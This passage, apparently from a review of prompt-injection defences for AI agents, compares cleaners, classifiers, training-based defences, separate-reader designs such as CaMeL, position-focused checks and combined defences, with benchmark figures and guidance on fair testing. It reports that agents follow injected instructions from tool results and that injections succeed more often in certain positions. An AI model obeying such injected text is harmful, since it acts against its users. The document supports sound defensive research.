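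Some instructions in tool results are legitimate. Dhouib and colleagues give the example of a service that asks for a confirmation code it has sent to the user's inbox. A cleaner that deleted every command would leave the agent stuck at that step. *INFUSE* (2026) describes a cleaner that removes commands but keeps code, file paths and structured data unchanged. This protects material that an agent often needs but leaves it uncleaned.

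Filters can also lower attack success by disrupting the agent's work. In tests by Dhouib and colleagues, PromptGuard 2, a published classifier, cut attack success against Gemma on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%. Without an attack, the filter had no effect on task completion.

RAISED tries to get the effect of cleaning the context through training, without removing the injection. A copy of the model learns to give the same next-word probabilities when an injection is present as the original gave when it was absent. With Gemma, this cut attack success on AgentDojo to 1.0%, while task completion without an attack fell only from 84.5% to 83.5%. Dhouib and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, so it is unclear how well the defence holds up against attackers who adapt to it.

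### Having a separate model read the text

Another arrangement keeps untrusted text away from the model that acts. In a separate call, a model without access to tools reads the article and returns an answer in a restricted form. If the question is when to sow tomatoes, for example, the software might accept only the name of a month, so the flower sentence could not reach the model that acts.

Restricting the reader to a fixed set of answers limits how much an attacker can convey. With *n* permitted answers, each answer carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, which is 1 bit for yes or no and about 3.6 bits for a month. The injected text no longer competes to determine what the agent does next, but an attacker can still try to make the reader choose the wrong month. The method is also of little use for summaries, which need free text.

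CaMeL, which combines a separate reader with the software-enforced labels described in the previous section, provides some evidence. Wang and colleagues tested it alongside sandwiching and a cleaner called PromptArmor. The three benchmarks cover personal assistants (AppWorld), customer service (VitaBench) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench). "Score" is the agent's score on its normal tasks without an attack:

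| Defence | AppWorld: attack success | AppWorld: score | VitaBench: attack success | VitaBench: score | Terminal-Bench: attack success | Terminal-Bench: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% | 45.9% | 96.0% | 44.4% | 82.2% |
| Repeated request | 20.8% | 73.6% | 24.7% | 88.8% | 22.2% | 68.9% |
| PromptArmor | 35.4% | 78.0% | 43.5% | 90.5% | 35.6% | 82.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 33.7% | – | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |

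Repeating the request stopped more attacks than PromptArmor did, even though PromptArmor is meant to remove the injection. PromptArmor had reported near-zero attack success on benchmarks such as AgentDojo, which suggests that the defence works much better against familiar attacks than against ones an attacker keeps revising. PromptArmor interfered less with the agent's normal work than repetition did.

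No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent lost more than half of its score on AppWorld and all of it on Terminal-Bench, where the next command often depends on the output of the last one. It also used about 2.3 times as many tokens. Wang and colleagues note that they had trouble delivering the injected text to CaMeL, so some attacks may have failed because the text never reached it. The test also doesn't show how much separate reading, rather than CaMeL's other rules, contributed to the protection, the lower scores and the extra token use.

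### Deciding where to look most closely

Cleaning every tool result takes a lot of resources, so some researchers propose focusing on the most dangerous ones. Rashidi suggests cleaning only the first result. A perfect cleaner used this way would have stopped 12 of the 18 successful attacks (67%) in his study of GPT-4o-mini. He did not test a cleaner, and one that caught only half of the injections would have stopped about six attacks.

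The 67% also depends on where Rashidi put the attacks. Let $a_d$ be the share of attacks that place their text in result *d*, and $s_d$ the success rate there. The share of successes that come from the first result is

$$\frac{a_1 s_1}{\sum_d a_d s_d}$$

Rashidi ran 20 trials for each of five positions, so every $a_d$ is 0.2. With success rates of 60%, 20%, 10%, 0% and 0%, the formula gives 0.12/0.18, or 67%. If attackers learned about the defence and put all their text in the second result, $a_1$ would be zero and the cleaner would stop nothing. Attacks would succeed 20% of the time, as they did in that position without the cleaner. In the four file-reading tasks, the rate would be 75%. Rashidi makes the same point. Cleaning the first two results, as he recommends for tasks that involve files, still leaves a known point after which nothing is cleaned.

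Mou and colleagues propose stricter checks in an agent's early steps and closer attention to the last fields of a tool result, where injections succeeded most often in their tests. A developer could also check certain kinds of source more closely, such as README files for a coding agent.

The vulnerable positions in the context differ between models, as they did between GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Guo and colleagues' tests. A developer who tuned the checks for one of these models would have to measure the vulnerable positions again before switching to the other.

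The effect of an injection's position also depends on the kind of attack. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that sort search results by relevance. When a model compared only two passages, it made little difference whether the injection was at the start or the end of its passage. When it compared several at once, injections at the end did better by roughly 20 points with most Qwen3 models under one type of attack, and by 10 to 20 points with Gemma 3 models under another.

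A detector's accuracy can also depend on where injected instructions appear. The detector in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) found them most easily at the beginning of a document and least easily in the middle. Extra checks at the end of each document, where GPT-4o was most likely to follow injected instructions, would not improve detection in the middle.

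Extra scrutiny is therefore safer when it adds to a basic check on everything than when it replaces that check. A developer can also rank sources by who can write to them. This doesn't change with the model, since a stranger can post a review or send an email whichever model reads it.

### Combining defences

Since each of these defences fails in a different way, using several together seems sensible. Chen and colleagues compared 66 set-ups in *DefenseComposer*, including the undefended agent, and found that adding more defences often made the agent less useful without making it safer. These are some of the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last two columns use attacks designed for each combination, run against the defended agent and then against the same agent with no defence:

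| Defences | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attacks | Tailored attacks, defended | Same attacks, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | – | – |
| Delimiters and tool filter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Action checker and one cleaner | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.0% |
| Spotlighting, action checker and two cleaners | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

With all four defences in the last row, the agent completed two of its 40 tasks, so its perfect record against fixed attacks is weak evidence that it can resist them. Under tailored attacks, it was no safer than the agent with only delimiters and a tool filter.

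The tailored attacks differed in strength, so comparing only the defended rates can be misleading. The action checker and single cleaner have the highest defended rate, 11.0%, but they stopped three quarters of the attacks that worked on the undefended agent. The four defences stopped fewer than half of the attacks that worked without them.

Interference between defences caused 30 of the 38 task failures by the agent with four defences. In another combination, software repeated the user's request after every tool result, and a cleaner then deleted the repeated request as a suspected command. This happened with all 13 tool results in one banking task. Cleaning only the outside text and restoring the request afterwards fixed the problem and reduced calls to the cleaner from 61 to 48.

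A similar problem arose when a paraphraser altered a message that the user wanted the agent to post word for word. The agent found the right channel but posted the wrong text. Keeping the original request alongside the paraphrase raised task completion for that combination from 32.5% to 40.0%, still half the undefended agent's rate.

### What a fair test must hold fixed

To test whether repeating the request protects the tomato assistant, a developer should compare runs that include the second copy with runs that have a harmless passage of equal length in its place, using the same flower sentence each time. The second copy lengthens the context and moves the flower sentence further from the end, and the harmless passage does the same. Without this passage, an improvement might come from the added distance rather than the repeated request.

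To test whether an arrangement makes the model less obedient, the developer should compare only runs in which the model read the flower sentence. A cleaner works by keeping the sentence from reaching the model, so the developer should also measure the cleaner's overall success rate and how often it let the sentence through.

A fair comparison of defences must also keep the model and the tasks the same. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing their Meta-SecAlign results directly with those of the undefended DeepSeek agent, because Meta-SecAlign runs on a Llama model. CaMeL could not run on VitaBench, so averaging each defence over the benchmarks it completed would compare results from different tasks.

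Keeping the attack's wording fixed isolates the effect of the arrangement, but it shows little about how the arrangement would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. A second round of tests should let the attacker revise the wording and placement, with the same number of attempts against every arrangement, including the undefended one. An assistant that does almost nothing will rarely carry out an attack, so in both rounds the developer should also record how many of the user's tasks the assistant completes.
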